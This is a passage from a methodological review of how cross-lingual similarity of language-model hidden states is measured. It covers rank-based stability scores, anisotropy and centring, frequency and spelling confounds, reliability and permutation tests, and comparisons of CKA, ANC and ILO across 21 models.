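Using each word's nearest neighbours as anchors avoids a fixed list, but some anchors may still be unsuitable. Karidi and colleagues draw each word's 100 neighbours from a list of 1,016 concepts. That is about a tenth of the list, and some words have few close relatives in it. The neighbours of "soft" include "red", "sea" and "hand" in English, and "meat", "beautiful" and "rich" in German. "Soft" was among the three least aligned words in two of their three variants, perhaps partly because it lacked suitable anchors.

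To test the effect of the list, they removed 5, 10 or 15 semantic domains from it, a thousand times each. The correlations between the new and original results ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. This suggests that averages over domains, which they compared, depend little on the exact list, but the scores of individual words may have changed more. To check a single word, one can recompute its score with many random halves of the anchor list and report the range.

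### Layers, tokens and sentences

Karidi and colleagues also computed their scores from three kinds of vector. The first came from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. The second was the average over all twelve layers of mBERT, an older multilingual model. The third used only mBERT's last layer, with a word's vectors collected from up to 1,000 sentences. The words, languages and general method were the same, yet the scores of individual words correlated at only about 0.5 between variants. Because fastText is a different model, not all of the disagreement is due to how they extracted the vectors. For averages over semantic domains, the correlation reached 0.93. A claim about one word therefore needs support from more than one extraction method, while a claim about a whole domain, such as kinship terms, depends less on the choice of method.

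**Layer.** Most studies compare the same layer in both languages, but a word that the tokeniser has cut into pieces may need a few more layers before its state reflects the whole word. Computing the score for every pair of layers would show whether "mbwa" at layer 8 matches "dog" at layer 5 better than "dog" at layer 8. Researchers who pick the layers with the highest score should do so on one set of items and report the score on another.

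Some researchers average the hidden states over all of a word's tokens instead of using the state at its last token. If a word is one token in English and three in Swahili, averaging compares the state for the complete English word with a mixture that includes states from before the Swahili word was complete.

*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much token counts can matter. The study used questions that mix English with another language, some with English grammar and inserted foreign words, others with foreign grammar and inserted English words. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each question and measured whether the result was closer to the pure English version or to the pure foreign one. Questions with English grammar were closer to English, but they also had more English tokens (59% on average, against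 40%). When the researchers kept only questions with between 45% and 55% English tokens, grammar still had an effect, but the gap between the two kinds of question fell by more than two-thirds, from 1.30 to 0.38 in Aya-Expanse-8B and from 1.74 to 0.55 in Qwen3.5-9B.

A study of translated words can apply the same control by reporting the number of tokens per word in each language and repeating the analysis on items with equal token counts. It should also follow Park and colleagues in leaving instructions and formatting out of the average, because text shared by every prompt makes all the states more alike.

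**Isolated words and sentences.** A word on its own may not identify its language. English "chat" and French "chat" (cat) have the same letters, so if nothing comes before them, the model computes the same hidden state for both. A sentence can settle the language and often the sense. But if the English and Swahili sentences are translations of each other, the surrounding words may produce the agreement. For example, "the postman ran away from the dog" and its Swahili translation share the postman and the running as well as the dog. To measure this effect, one can replace "mbwa" (dog) in the Swahili sentence with "jiwe" (stone) and see how far the score falls. If it hardly falls, the score mostly measured the surrounding words.

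### Background similarity

In many language models, hidden states point in nearly the same direction whatever the input, a tendency known as anisotropy. Park and colleagues measured it by taking pairs of unrelated English questions and averaging the cosine similarity between them. Across ten models, the average ranged from 0.79 to 0.98. (Some of this may reflect what the inputs had in common, since all of them were questions and all were in English.)

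One can picture each state as a common vector, shared by all inputs, plus a part specific to the item. If the specific parts are equally long, and at right angles to the common vector and to each other, the cosine between two unrelated items is

c² / (c² + s²)

where c is the length of the common vector and s that of the specific part. A cosine of 0.79 means that the common vector is about twice as long as the specific part. At 0.98, it is about seven times as long.

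To compare cosines between models, Park and colleagues rescale them so that unrelated inputs score 0 on average and identical ones score 1. If μ is the average cosine between unrelated inputs,

corrected cosine = (cosine − μ) / (1 − μ)

They do this layer by layer. Applying the formula to their overall figures for four of the models shows what a raw cosine of 0.95 would mean in each.

| Model | Cosine between unrelated questions | A raw cosine of 0.95 after correction |
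|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.794 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.873 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.932 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.979 | −1.39 |

A cosine of 0.95 between two questions indicates strong similarity in Aya, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B it means they are less alike than an average unrelated pair. The correction also magnifies small errors when μ is close to 1. A difference of 0.01 in the raw cosine becomes 0.05 in Aya but 0.48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

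This correction does not affect a profile score, because it shifts and scales all of an item's cosines equally, which leaves their ranks unchanged. Changing the ranks requires removing the common vector from the hidden states before computing the cosines. Subtracting each language's average from its hidden states also removes this vector, and that step is already needed to correct for the shift between languages.

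The average has to come from a large enough sample, and the samples for the two languages should match in content. With very few items, each one strongly influences the average, and subtracting the average creates relations that were not there before. With only two items, the centred vectors always point in opposite directions. If the English average comes from news and the Swahili one from religious texts, the difference between them includes the difference in topic. Averaging over a few thousand translated sentences would avoid both problems.

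Centring doesn't remove dimensions that vary much more than the rest, like some of those that Timkey and van Schijndel found in older language models. Suppose three words have the following vectors after centring:

| | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| cat | −20 | 2 | 1 |
| stone | 20 | −2 | −1 |

"Dog" has a cosine of 0.98 with "stone" and −0.98 with "cat", almost entirely because of the first dimension. Dividing that dimension by 20, which brings it to the scale of the others, changes the cosines to −0.67 and 0.67. If the first dimension reflected something unrelated to meaning, such as how common a word is, every anchor's rank would depend on it in both languages, and the profile scores could be high for that reason alone. Reporting profile scores with and without dividing each dimension by its standard deviation is useful because a large change means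 that a few dimensions determined the result.

### Word frequency and shared spelling

Common words tend to have common translations. If a model's hidden states separate common words from rare ones, frequency will partly determine the order of the anchors in every language, and the orders will agree whether or not the model represents the anchors' meanings similarly across languages. The ordering score has the same weakness, because if the words used to build a danger direction differ in frequency as well as in danger, the direction may partly rank items by how common they are.

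A partial correlation estimates the agreement that remains once one accounts for a third ranking. For rankings x and y in two languages and a frequency ranking z,

ρ(x, y given z) = (ρxy − ρxz · ρyz) / √( (1 − ρxz²)(1 − ρyz²) )

Suppose an ordering score is 0.6, and the positions in each language correlate with frequency at 0.7. The partial correlation controlling for frequency is (0.6 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.22, so frequency could account for most of the agreement.

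Karidi and colleagues found almost no relation between a word's frequency and its profile score, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.06 in their three variants. This shows that common words don't score higher than rare ones, but frequency could still help to put the anchors in the same order for all words. A simpler measure, the number of neighbours that a word and its translation share, did correlate with frequency, at 0.6, when averaged over semantic domains.

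Shared spelling can produce agreement even more directly. "Hotel" is the same word in English and Spanish, so a left-to-right model given only this word computes the same hidden state for both languages. Before centring, the coordinate score is exactly 1, whatever the model has learned about hotels. Swahili "hoteli" may share some tokens with the English word, which would have a similar but weaker effect. Researchers can check for this by reporting separate scores for items whose translations look alike and items whose translations don't.

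Comparing languages with different scripts rules out shared spelling, but the script itself also has an effect. Park and colleagues took 49 of their mixed Hindi–English questions and wrote the Hindi parts in both Devanagari, the usual script, and Latin letters. In Aya-Expanse-8B, the gap between questions with English grammar and those with Hindi grammar was 1.08 in Devanagari and 3.74 in Latin letters, although the wording was the same. So if English–Hindi scores are lower than English–Swahili scores, script may explain part of the difference.

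### Two readings of a low score

Suppose the translations, anchors and vectors all pass these checks, and "pig" still has a low profile score between English and Arabic. Apart from measurement noise, the low score has two possible explanations. The model may represent pigs inconsistently, perhaps because it was trained on too little Arabic. Or English and Arabic speakers may use the two words differently, in which case a model that represents both languages well should get a low score.

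Karidi and colleagues found that "pig" was less well aligned between English and Arabic than between English and German. Its neighbours in English and German included foods such as butter and salt, while those in Arabic were all animals. They suggest that the Islamic prohibition on pork may be the reason. If so, the difference reflects how people write in Arabic, and a score of 1 would mean that the model did not represent it.

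The score is the same under both explanations, so distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the model. Ideally, English and Arabic speakers would each rate how similar a pig is to every anchor. If the two groups' rankings correlated at 0.9 and the model's at 0.3, the error would be in the model. If both correlations were 0.3, we would still need to check that the model's Arabic ranking matched the Arabic speakers' ranking, because two rankings can correlate equally with a third and still differ from each other.

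Karidi and colleagues note a lack of ratings of how closely translations match across languages, so they used a database of lexical gaps in kinship terms. Many languages, for example, have no general word for "cousin", only narrower ones that depend on sex, age or side of the family. If low scores reflect real differences between languages, pairs of languages with similar gaps should score higher on kinship words. This held for scores based on mBERT but not for those based on fastText. The result supports the second explanation for part of the variation, but only for kinship and only for differences between pairs of languages.

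They also found lower scores for words that languages replace more quickly, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. The same was true for fastText, whose vectors don't come from a single multilingual model, so poor sharing between languages inside such a model can't explain the fastText result.

Context can sometimes help show whether a low score comes from a word's second meaning or from differences in what people write about the concept. "Brother" had a low score between English and Hebrew, possibly because the Hebrew word also means "hearth". If so, using the word in sentences about families should raise the score. Clarifying the meaning of "pig" should do little, because both words mean the same animal and the difference lies in what people write about it.

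## How much of a score is noise or chance?

"Pig" may also score low between English and Arabic because the measurement is noisy. A model always computes the same hidden state for the same text, but the rankings are based on only a sample of possible sentences, and other sentences about pigs would give slightly different rankings. If two English rankings of the same anchors, made from different sentences, hardly agree, an English and an Arabic ranking probably won't agree either, even if the model represents the two words very similarly.

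### The correction for attenuation

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, treats a measured value as the sum of a true value and an error. Let an item's measured position on a concept direction be x = t + e in English and y = u + f in Swahili. The true values t and u are the averages over an unlimited supply of sentences, and the errors e and f are unrelated to the true values and to each other. The reliability of the English measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the true values:

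Rx = Var(t) / Var(x)

This is also the correlation between two repetitions of the measurement, because they share t but have separate errors.

The errors widen the spread of the measured positions but leave the covariance between the languages unchanged, so Cov(x, y) = Cov(t, u). Since SD(t) = SD(x)·√Rx, and likewise for Swahili,

r observed = Cov(t, u) / (SD(x)·SD(y)) = r true · √(Rx · Ry)

and therefore

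r true = r observed / √(Rx · Ry)

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.55, with a reliability of 0.80 in English and 0.50 in Swahili. Corrected for this unreliability, the correlation is 0.55/√(0.80 × 0.50), or about 0.87. Even perfect agreement between the true positions would give an observed correlation of only 0.63, so 0.55 is close to the maximum.

If only one of the two measures being correlated is noisy, with a reliability of 0.50, the highest possible correlation is √0.50, or 0.71. This maximum, often called the noise ceiling, is easy to confuse with the reliability itself. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on this mistake in comparisons of models with brain recordings.

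The derivation holds for Pearson's correlation but is only approximate for Spearman's rho, because the same error changes an item's rank more where positions are crowded. The approximation is good when the positions follow a bell curve. For example, with a true Pearson correlation of 0.9 and the reliabilities above, the true rho is 0.891 and the corrected rho is 0.895.

### Estimating reliability

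The most common method is to split the data in half. For the profile of "dog", a researcher could collect 200 English sentences for "dog" and for each anchor, divide every set at random into two halves, and compute one profile from each half. The correlation between the two profiles is the split-half reliability, r. It is too low for the full data, because averaging over twice as many sentences halves the error variance. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for this:

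R = 2r / (1 + r)

A split-half correlation of 0.60 thus becomes a reliability of 0.75. Researchers usually repeat the split many times and average the results.

*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) applies the correction to RSA. The study compared the distances between scenes in a vision model with the corresponding distances in people's brain responses, averaged over participants. The brain distances had a split-half reliability of 0.578, or 0.732 after the Spearman–Brown adjustment. Correcting for this reliability raised the best model's correlation from 0.390 to 0.390/√0.732 = 0.456. The formula includes only the brain distances' reliability because the model always computes the same distances from the same images.

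A language model's hidden states count as free of noise in this way if the claim is about one fixed set of sentences. If the claim is about the word "dog" in general, the sentences are a sample, and the researcher has to vary them. If the claim is about a type of model, training is a further source of variation. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates this variation for image models by training ten copies of each model and correlating the predictions of every pair of copies.

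Two halves of one corpus share its topics and style, so comparing them counts the effects of topic and style as part of the true value. Using a second corpus gives a stricter estimate. Thompson and colleagues judge their scores across languages against a within-English baseline. If the hidden states come from prompts, one can paraphrase the prompts and compare the results. If a concept direction comes from stories, one can build a second version from a separate set of stories.

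Reliability can also differ between kinds of concept. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) uses descriptions of each word's meaning from about 30 people. After the Spearman–Brown adjustment, their reliability was 0.968 for concrete words and 0.909 for abstract ones. If hidden states are also less reliable for abstract words, and by a wider margin, abstract concepts will score lower across languages even if the model represents them just as consistently as concrete ones.

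### When the correction misleads

Dividing by a low reliability magnifies errors. In the example above, suppose the Swahili reliability of 0.50 could be anything from 0.35 to 0.65. The corrected correlation would be 1.04, which is impossible, at the low end and 0.76 at the high end. If the reliability were 0.10 in both languages, an observed correlation of 0.10, which could easily be chance, would be corrected to 1.

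The correction is also too large if the errors in the two languages are related, which is likely when the Swahili sentences are translations of the English ones. For example, an unusual English sentence about a dog that guards a prison raises the position of "dog" on the danger direction, and its translation raises the position of "mbwa" too. These shared errors raise the observed correlation, and dividing by the reliabilities inflates it further. Using different sentences in the two languages avoids this.

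Estimates of the noise ceiling can also be biased. Maier and colleagues show that one common estimator treats real differences between repetitions as noise, which makes the ceiling too low and a score divided by it too high. For weak signals and short recordings, the same estimator can make the ceiling too high, because it replaces negative estimates with zero but keeps those that are too high by chance.

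A safer use of the formula is to predict how far noise could lower a correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines whether irrelevant text added to a prompt affects the same questions in different language models. The correlations between models were close to zero, although the effects were fairly reproducible, with an average split-half correlation of 0.73 on one benchmark. On that benchmark, noise would have lowered a true correlation of 0.30 to no less than 0.22, so noise alone couldn't explain the result.

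It is best to report the uncorrected score in any case. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), which compares models with people, gives the formula for the corrected score but reports the uncorrected correlation alongside the reliability of the human data.

### What chance alone would give

A permutation test shows what scores to expect if translations had nothing in common. The researcher keeps the English positions, shuffles the item labels in Swahili so that "dog" might get the position of "jiwe" (stone), and recomputes rho. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculate the p-value from K shuffles as

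p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing) / (K + 1)

If 12 of 999 shuffles reach the observed score, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. The test needs enough items. Four animals have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match has a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042.

Rho averages zero when rankings are shuffled, but many other similarity scores do not, which can make them misleading. In a second experiment, *The Score Is Not the Structure* (the study of agreement probes introduced earlier) trained language models to arrange 627 sentences the way human brain responses do. It measured the match with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of vectors arrange the same items identically. In the smallest model, training raised the score from 0.10 to 0.34, against a ceiling of about 0.54. But the score still reached 0.31 when the brain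 responses were assigned to the wrong sentences before training, so only about 0.03 of the gain depended on pairing each sentence with its own brain response.

Shuffling the anchors is too easy a test for a profile score, because some anchors may be close to almost every word in both languages, which makes all profiles agree to some extent. Mismatched pairs such as "dog" and "jiwe" (stone) can be used to measure this shared agreement, as they are for the coordinate score. If mismatched pairs average 0.45 and true translations average 0.62, only the difference of 0.17 is specific to the items. Mismatched pairs from the same domain, such as "dog" and "paka" (cat), make the test stricter because they also remove the similarity that all animals share.

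Grouped items need similar care. In the earlier example, rho was 0.54 only because both languages ranked the three fruits below the three weapons. Shuffling the fruits only among themselves, and the weapons likewise, gives an average rho of 0.77, and 0.54 is the lowest value any such shuffle can produce. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped items need shuffles restricted in this way.

Choosing the best layer also raises a score by chance. Comparing all 32 layers in one language with all 32 in another gives 1,024 scores, and the highest will be well above the average even for unrelated items. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers at once and record the highest score, so that the chance level also reflects choosing the best pair of layers. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. Earlier work had found that more capable language models were more similar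 to vision models. With this calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

If a study correlates each language's ranking with the average over all languages, part of the agreement can also be automatic, because the average includes that language. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* gives the correlation expected from pure noise as about 1/√n, which is 0.128 for its 61 participants. For ten languages it would be 0.32, so it is better to leave each language out of the average it is compared with.

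### Scores from few items

With few items, ρ varies a lot by chance. Fisher's transformation, z = ½·ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), gives an approximate confidence interval for ρ. The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of items.

| Number of items | Rho needed for p < 0.05 (two-sided) | Approximate 95% interval for an observed rho of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
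| 50 | 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The first row applies to *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, whose rankings contain only 16 items. Of its 36 correlations across six models and six language pairs, 15 exceed the threshold of about 0.50. The paper interprets low values as evidence that translation rearranges a model's stereotypes, but it also acknowledges that 16 items give little statistical power. For example, Claude's correlation of 0.255 between English and Korean has an approximate interval from −0.28 to 0.67, so it is compatible with both no agreement and fairly strong agreement.

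Noise may also explain some of the low values. HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, has the lowest mean correlation (0.132), but it describes men and women almost identically, with an overall gap of at most 0.18 standard deviations in any language. When the gaps are that small, the order of the items could be mostly random. Noise is a less likely explanation for Claude's low correlations, because its gaps are large. The study ran each condition 400 times, so splitting the runs in half and correlating the two rankings would show how reliable each ranking is.

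The same coefficient can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many items are ranked. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) examines how much worse models answer questions when a passage is not in English. Across 16 languages, rho between this loss and a language's resources is −0.594, with p = 0.015. A related analysis of human ratings gives a rho of −0.600, but p is 0.285 because it compares only five classes of languages.

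### Pairs are not independent observations

The usual p-value for an RSA score is much too small because the distances are not independent. A hundred items give 4,950 distances, and with that many independent observations a rho of only 0.03 would have a p-value below 0.05. But each item contributes to 99 of the distances, so if the model misplaces "dog" in Swahili, all 99 change together.

The remedy is to treat the items as the units. A Mantel test shuffles the items in one language, rearranges the rows and columns of that language's distance table to match, and recomputes rho. Bootstrapping gives an interval by drawing 100 items at random with replacement, recomputing rho from their distances, and repeating this many times. An item drawn twice has a distance of zero to its own copy in both languages, so those pairs should be left out to avoid inflating the score.

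Language pairs have the same problem. With ten languages, a poor set of Swahili translations affects nine of the 45 pairs. Intervals should therefore come from resampling languages when the claim is about languages in general, and from resampling items when it is about words in general. Similarly, da Silva and Eicher resample whole articles because the answers to several questions about one article are related.

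### When the probe fails in its own language

The main experiment in *The Score Is Not the Structure* has both unequal reliability and dependence between pairs. It used XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model, and 17 languages in which verbs agree with their subjects. For each language, the paper trained a probe on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the verb agreed, then tested it on the other 16 languages. Across the resulting 272 ordered language pairs, probe accuracy had a correlation of −0.66 with the syntactic distance between the languages. Probes tended to work less well in more distant languages, as one would expect if similar languages share more of their representation of agreement.

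Some probes didn't work even in their own language. On held-out sentences, where guessing gives 0.50, accuracy was 0.375 for Hindi, 0.433 for Urdu, 0.493 for Turkish and 0.497 for Arabic. When these probes also fail in other languages, that isn't evidence about whether the languages share structure, because the probes hadn't learned to detect the concept in the first place. Probes also tended to be less accurate in their own language when that language was farther, on average, from the others (a correlation of −0.74).

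The amount of training data doesn't explain this. Sixteen probes had 180 training pairs each, and Basque, with only 163, reached 0.755. The cause remains unknown. The Hindi result is significantly below chance, which could mean that the labels were reversed or the verb was wrongly located. Leaving out only Hindi hardly changes the results.

Without all four languages, 156 pairs remain and the correlation falls to −0.47, which halves the explained variance. The study computed intervals by resampling languages:

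| | Correlation of transfer with distance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 languages | −0.66 | −0.79 to −0.50 |
| 13 languages with working probes | −0.47 | −0.77 to +0.18 |

The second interval includes zero, but a permutation test on the 13 languages gives p = 0.025. There is therefore some evidence that transfer declines with distance, but the size of the decline is very uncertain.

The four excluded languages are among the five most distant, and removing them narrows the range of distances, which tends to weaken a correlation even if every probe works. The weaker correlation without them therefore doesn't show that failed probes caused half of the original relationship. Of the 2,380 ways to exclude four languages, only three others narrow the range as much, and they give correlations of −0.46, −0.33 and −0.48. The study concludes that this sample can't separate the effect of distance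 from that of unreliable probes. That would take distant languages with working probes. An attenuation formula can't correct for a probe at chance, because there is no signal to scale up.

Results from the same 17 languages also show that treating language pairs as independent can overstate significance. The study added one language's agreement direction to the model's hidden states while the model processed another language, and measured how much this strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences. The benefit seemed to decline with distance, with p = 0.0006 when the 272 pairs were treated as independent. When the study shuffled languages instead, p rose to 0.155. The decline in probe transfer across all 17 languages remained significant under the same shuffling test, with p = 0.0001.

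### What to report beside a stability score

A paper that reports a stability score should also give:

- which score it is, with the layer, the token position and either the anchors or the language of the concept direction;
- the number of items and languages, and how many items it left out;
- the reliability in each language, and whether the repetitions used new sentences, paraphrases, another corpus or another training run;
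- the uncorrected score and its ceiling, √(Rx · Ry), even if it also gives a corrected score;
- the score for mismatched translations, including some from the same domain;
- a p-value from shuffles that repeat any search over layers;
- an interval from resampling items, languages or both, to match the claim;
- the accuracy of each probe in its own language;
- the result for every language pair as well as the mean.

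## How does rank correlation compare with other measures of cross-lingual similarity?

Many studies of cross-lingual similarity use one of about six other measures instead of the ordering, profile or coordinate score. Researchers have checked how well most of these measures predict a model's performance in other languages, which is an advantage over the three scores.

### Measures that match items with their translations

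The simplest measure is the centred cosine similarity of translations. One subtracts each language's average from its hidden states and computes cos(xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ and yᵢ are the centred states of item i in the two languages. This gives a number for each item, and the mean over items describes the language pair. Like the coordinate score, it needs a baseline of mismatched pairs. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* builds the baseline into a measure called the cosine gap:

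cosine gap = mean of cos(xᵢ, yᵢ) over translations − mean of cos(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs

The study uses uncentred states. With centred ones, the second term is usually close to zero.

Translation retrieval asks whether the nearest item in the other language is the translation. The score for a language pair is the share of items for which it is, and each item gets only a yes or a no. The share depends on the number of candidates, since guessing succeeds for one in four animals but only one in 1,012 sentences. It also depends on the direction of the search. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *From Neurons to Semantics*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences from the Tatoeba collection. For widely used languages, retrieval from English succeeded 24% of the time, and retrieval into English 55%. One cause of errors is that some vectors are close to almost everything. A correction called CSLS lowers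 the similarity of such vectors:

CSLS(x, y) = 2·cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r is a vector's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in the other language, usually the ten nearest.

A Procrustes mapping uses the rotation or reflection W that best aligns the two languages. With one item per row in the centred matrices X and Y, W minimises ‖XW − Y‖² and equals UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. For the turned Swahili animals, W is exactly the quarter turn. One must then measure retrieval or distance on items left out of the fit, because thirty vectors at right angles to one another can be rotated onto any other thirty such vectors of the same lengths, in any pairing. Vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions are often nearly at right angles, so a good fit on the items used to find W is weak evidence. A general linear map, fitted by least squares, is even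 more flexible.

### Measures of whole spaces

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations within each language. With X and Y as before, and ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, it is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) equals the cosine between two tables, one per language, that list the inner products of all items with one another. It is therefore closely related to representational similarity analysis (RSA), but it uses the values in the tables where RSA uses their ranks. Rotating one language's representations changes neither measure. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, is unaffected by any invertible linear map, including rotations.

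Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, argue that this tolerance is a mistake when both languages run through one model. A classifier trained on English gives each dimension a weight, and it can work in French only if the same dimensions respond in the same way. Their alternative, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), takes one dimension at a time and computes Pearson's correlation between its values on the same sentences in the two languages:

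ANC = (1/d) · Σ |r(dimension k in language A, dimension k in language B)|

The sum runs over all d dimensions. Like ANC, the coordinate score depends on the axes, but it correlates across dimensions within one item, while ANC correlates across items within one dimension. ANC therefore removes each dimension's typical level. That level can make the coordinate score high even for unrelated words. ANC's use of the absolute value is harder to justify. Del and Fishel point out that the next layer can reverse a sign with a negative weight, but that layer applies the same weights to both languages. If a dimension rises with danger in English and falls with it in French, a probe trained on English will apply the wrong sign to that dimension in French. Wilie and colleagues later defined ANC without the absolute value.

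Interlingual local overlap (ILO) measures how thoroughly the languages mix. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, pool the vectors of all languages and find each one's k nearest neighbours. A language's bridge score B is the share of its vectors whose neighbours include at least τ other languages. Its reachability R is the share of the other languages that appear at least once among the neighbours of any of its vectors. ILO is their harmonic mean:

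ILO = 2BR / (B + R)

Suppose there are ten languages, k is 5 and τ is 3. If 30% of the Turkish vectors have neighbours from three or more other languages, and all nine other languages appear somewhere among the neighbours, ILO is 2 × 0.3 × 1 / 1.3 = 0.46. ILO doesn't depend on whether the neighbours are translations, so a Turkish word for "dog" surrounded by French, German and Russian words for "stone" would count as much as one surrounded by words for "dog".

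### The same hidden states under different measures

These measures can give completely different results. For example, suppose the four invented animals have identical sizes and dangers in English and Swahili after centring, but also have a third dimension with much larger values. For mouse, dog, horse and lion, those values are 30, −30, 30 and −30 in English, and 30, 30, −30 and −30 in Swahili.

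| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordering score on the danger direction | 1 |
| ANC | 0.67 |
| Retrieval of Swahili from English, by cosine | 2 of 4 |
| RSA on distances | 0.09 |
| CKA | 0.01 |
| Mean centred cosine | 0.00 |

ANC weights all three dimensions equally, and two of them agree across the two languages. The ordering score uses only the danger dimension. The third dimension outweighs the other two in the remaining measures. If it were instead identical in both languages, CKA would be at least 0.98 no matter how the animals' sizes and dangers were shuffled in Swahili.

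Something like this may have happened in a real model. Del and Fishel trained three versions of XLM-R on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian text, differing only in where they rescaled their internal values. After further training on an English task (deciding how two sentences relate logically), all three scored 0.72 on that task in French and 0.70 to 0.72 in Bulgarian. But in one version, CKA between languages fell to about zero from the middle layer onwards, and did so again when they retrained it from a different random start. In those layers, retrieval still found the right French sentence among 10,000 more than half the time, and ANC was high. Del and Fishel suggest that a few dominant directions within each language may have lowered CKA, but they did not confirm this.

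The next table compares the measures with the three rank-based scores. As before, the profile score uses cosines after centring, and the ordering score uses directions recomputed after each change.

| Measure | One number for | Same vector added to every Swahili state | Every Swahili state doubled | Only Swahili rotated | Both rotated together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering score | a concept direction | no effect | no effect | changes with an English direction, not with a Swahili one | no effect |
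| Profile score | an item | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Coordinate score | an item | changes, unless centred | no effect | changes | changes |
| Centred cosine | an item, or a language pair | no effect | no effect | changes | no effect |
| Retrieval by cosine | an item (yes or no), or a language pair | changes, unless centred | no effect | changes | no effect |
| Procrustes, then cosine | an item, or a language pair | no effect, if centred | no effect | no effect | no effect |
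| CKA | a language pair | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| ANC | a language pair | no effect | no effect | changes | changes |
| ILO by cosine | a language | changes | no effect | changes | no effect |

Only the ordering score describes a single concept direction. ILO is the only measure that always responds to a shift between languages, because it doesn't remove each language's average. The profile score and CKA respond in the same way to all four changes, so how well CKA has predicted performance gives some idea of how well averaged profile scores would.

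### A test on 21 models

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compares CKA, ANC, ILO and a measure based on mixture models, all computed from 1,012 sentences in ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The 21 models tested come from five families (BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3) and have 125 million to 14 billion parameters. OPT, trained mostly on English, served as a baseline.

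Their criterion was zero-shot transfer, which they measured by training each model further on English examples of a task and testing it in the other languages. The five tasks were reading comprehension, logical inference between sentences, commonsense questions, topic classification and finding answers in a text. They averaged each model's results over the tasks to get its transfer score.

They then ranked the 21 models by each metric and by transfer, and computed Spearman's rho between the rankings. A stability score uses rho differently, to compare how items, anchors or dimensions rank in two languages inside one model. Here rho compares rankings of whole models, so a rho of 0.90 for ILO means that models with more overlap tend to transfer better, not that their representations agree at 0.90.

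| Metric | Rho with transfer | Controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | p when shuffling only within families | Rho without OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 | 0.78 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Mixture-model measure | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 | 0.66 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The test within families matters because model families differ in training data and design as well as in how much their languages overlap. When transfer scores are shuffled only inside each family, a metric has to predict which models transfer better within a family such as BLOOM. Only ILO passed both this test and the controls for size and task.

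ILO's lead over ANC is less secure than the table suggests. If the 21 models were independent, the approximate 95% intervals for the correlations with transfer would be 0.77 to 0.96 for ILO and 0.64 to 0.93 for ANC. Models in the same family are related, so the true uncertainty is larger. The two metrics have the same correlation with transfer within BLOOM (0.90) and within OPT (1.00). They differ only within Qwen3 (1.00 for ILO, 0.70 for ANC) and XGLM (−0.10 and −0.70), which have five models each. The largest XGLM model has the lowest ILO in its family, 0.24, but the best transfer score, 0.60. Multiplying ILO's p-value by four, to allow for the four metrics tested, raises it to 0.056.

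CKA has some value for ranking languages within one of these models, but little for ranking the models themselves. When Holmström and colleagues compared languages within each model, the median correlation between a language's CKA with English and transfer to that language was 0.47. The corresponding medians were 0.68 for ILO and 0.77 for ANC.

### Where the language information went

The mixture-model measure failed. It first reduces the hidden states of all languages to their leading principal components, the directions in which they vary most, keeping enough to cover 98% of the variance. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to each language's tokens in this reduced space. The score is the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own language's.

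In every model with a high score, two components were enough to reach 98%, although the full states had between 1,024 and 5,120 dimensions. The measure was therefore computed in only two dimensions, where the tokens of the ten languages overlapped almost completely. SmolLM3 scored 0.89 and Qwen3-8B 0.90, as if these models barely distinguished the languages.

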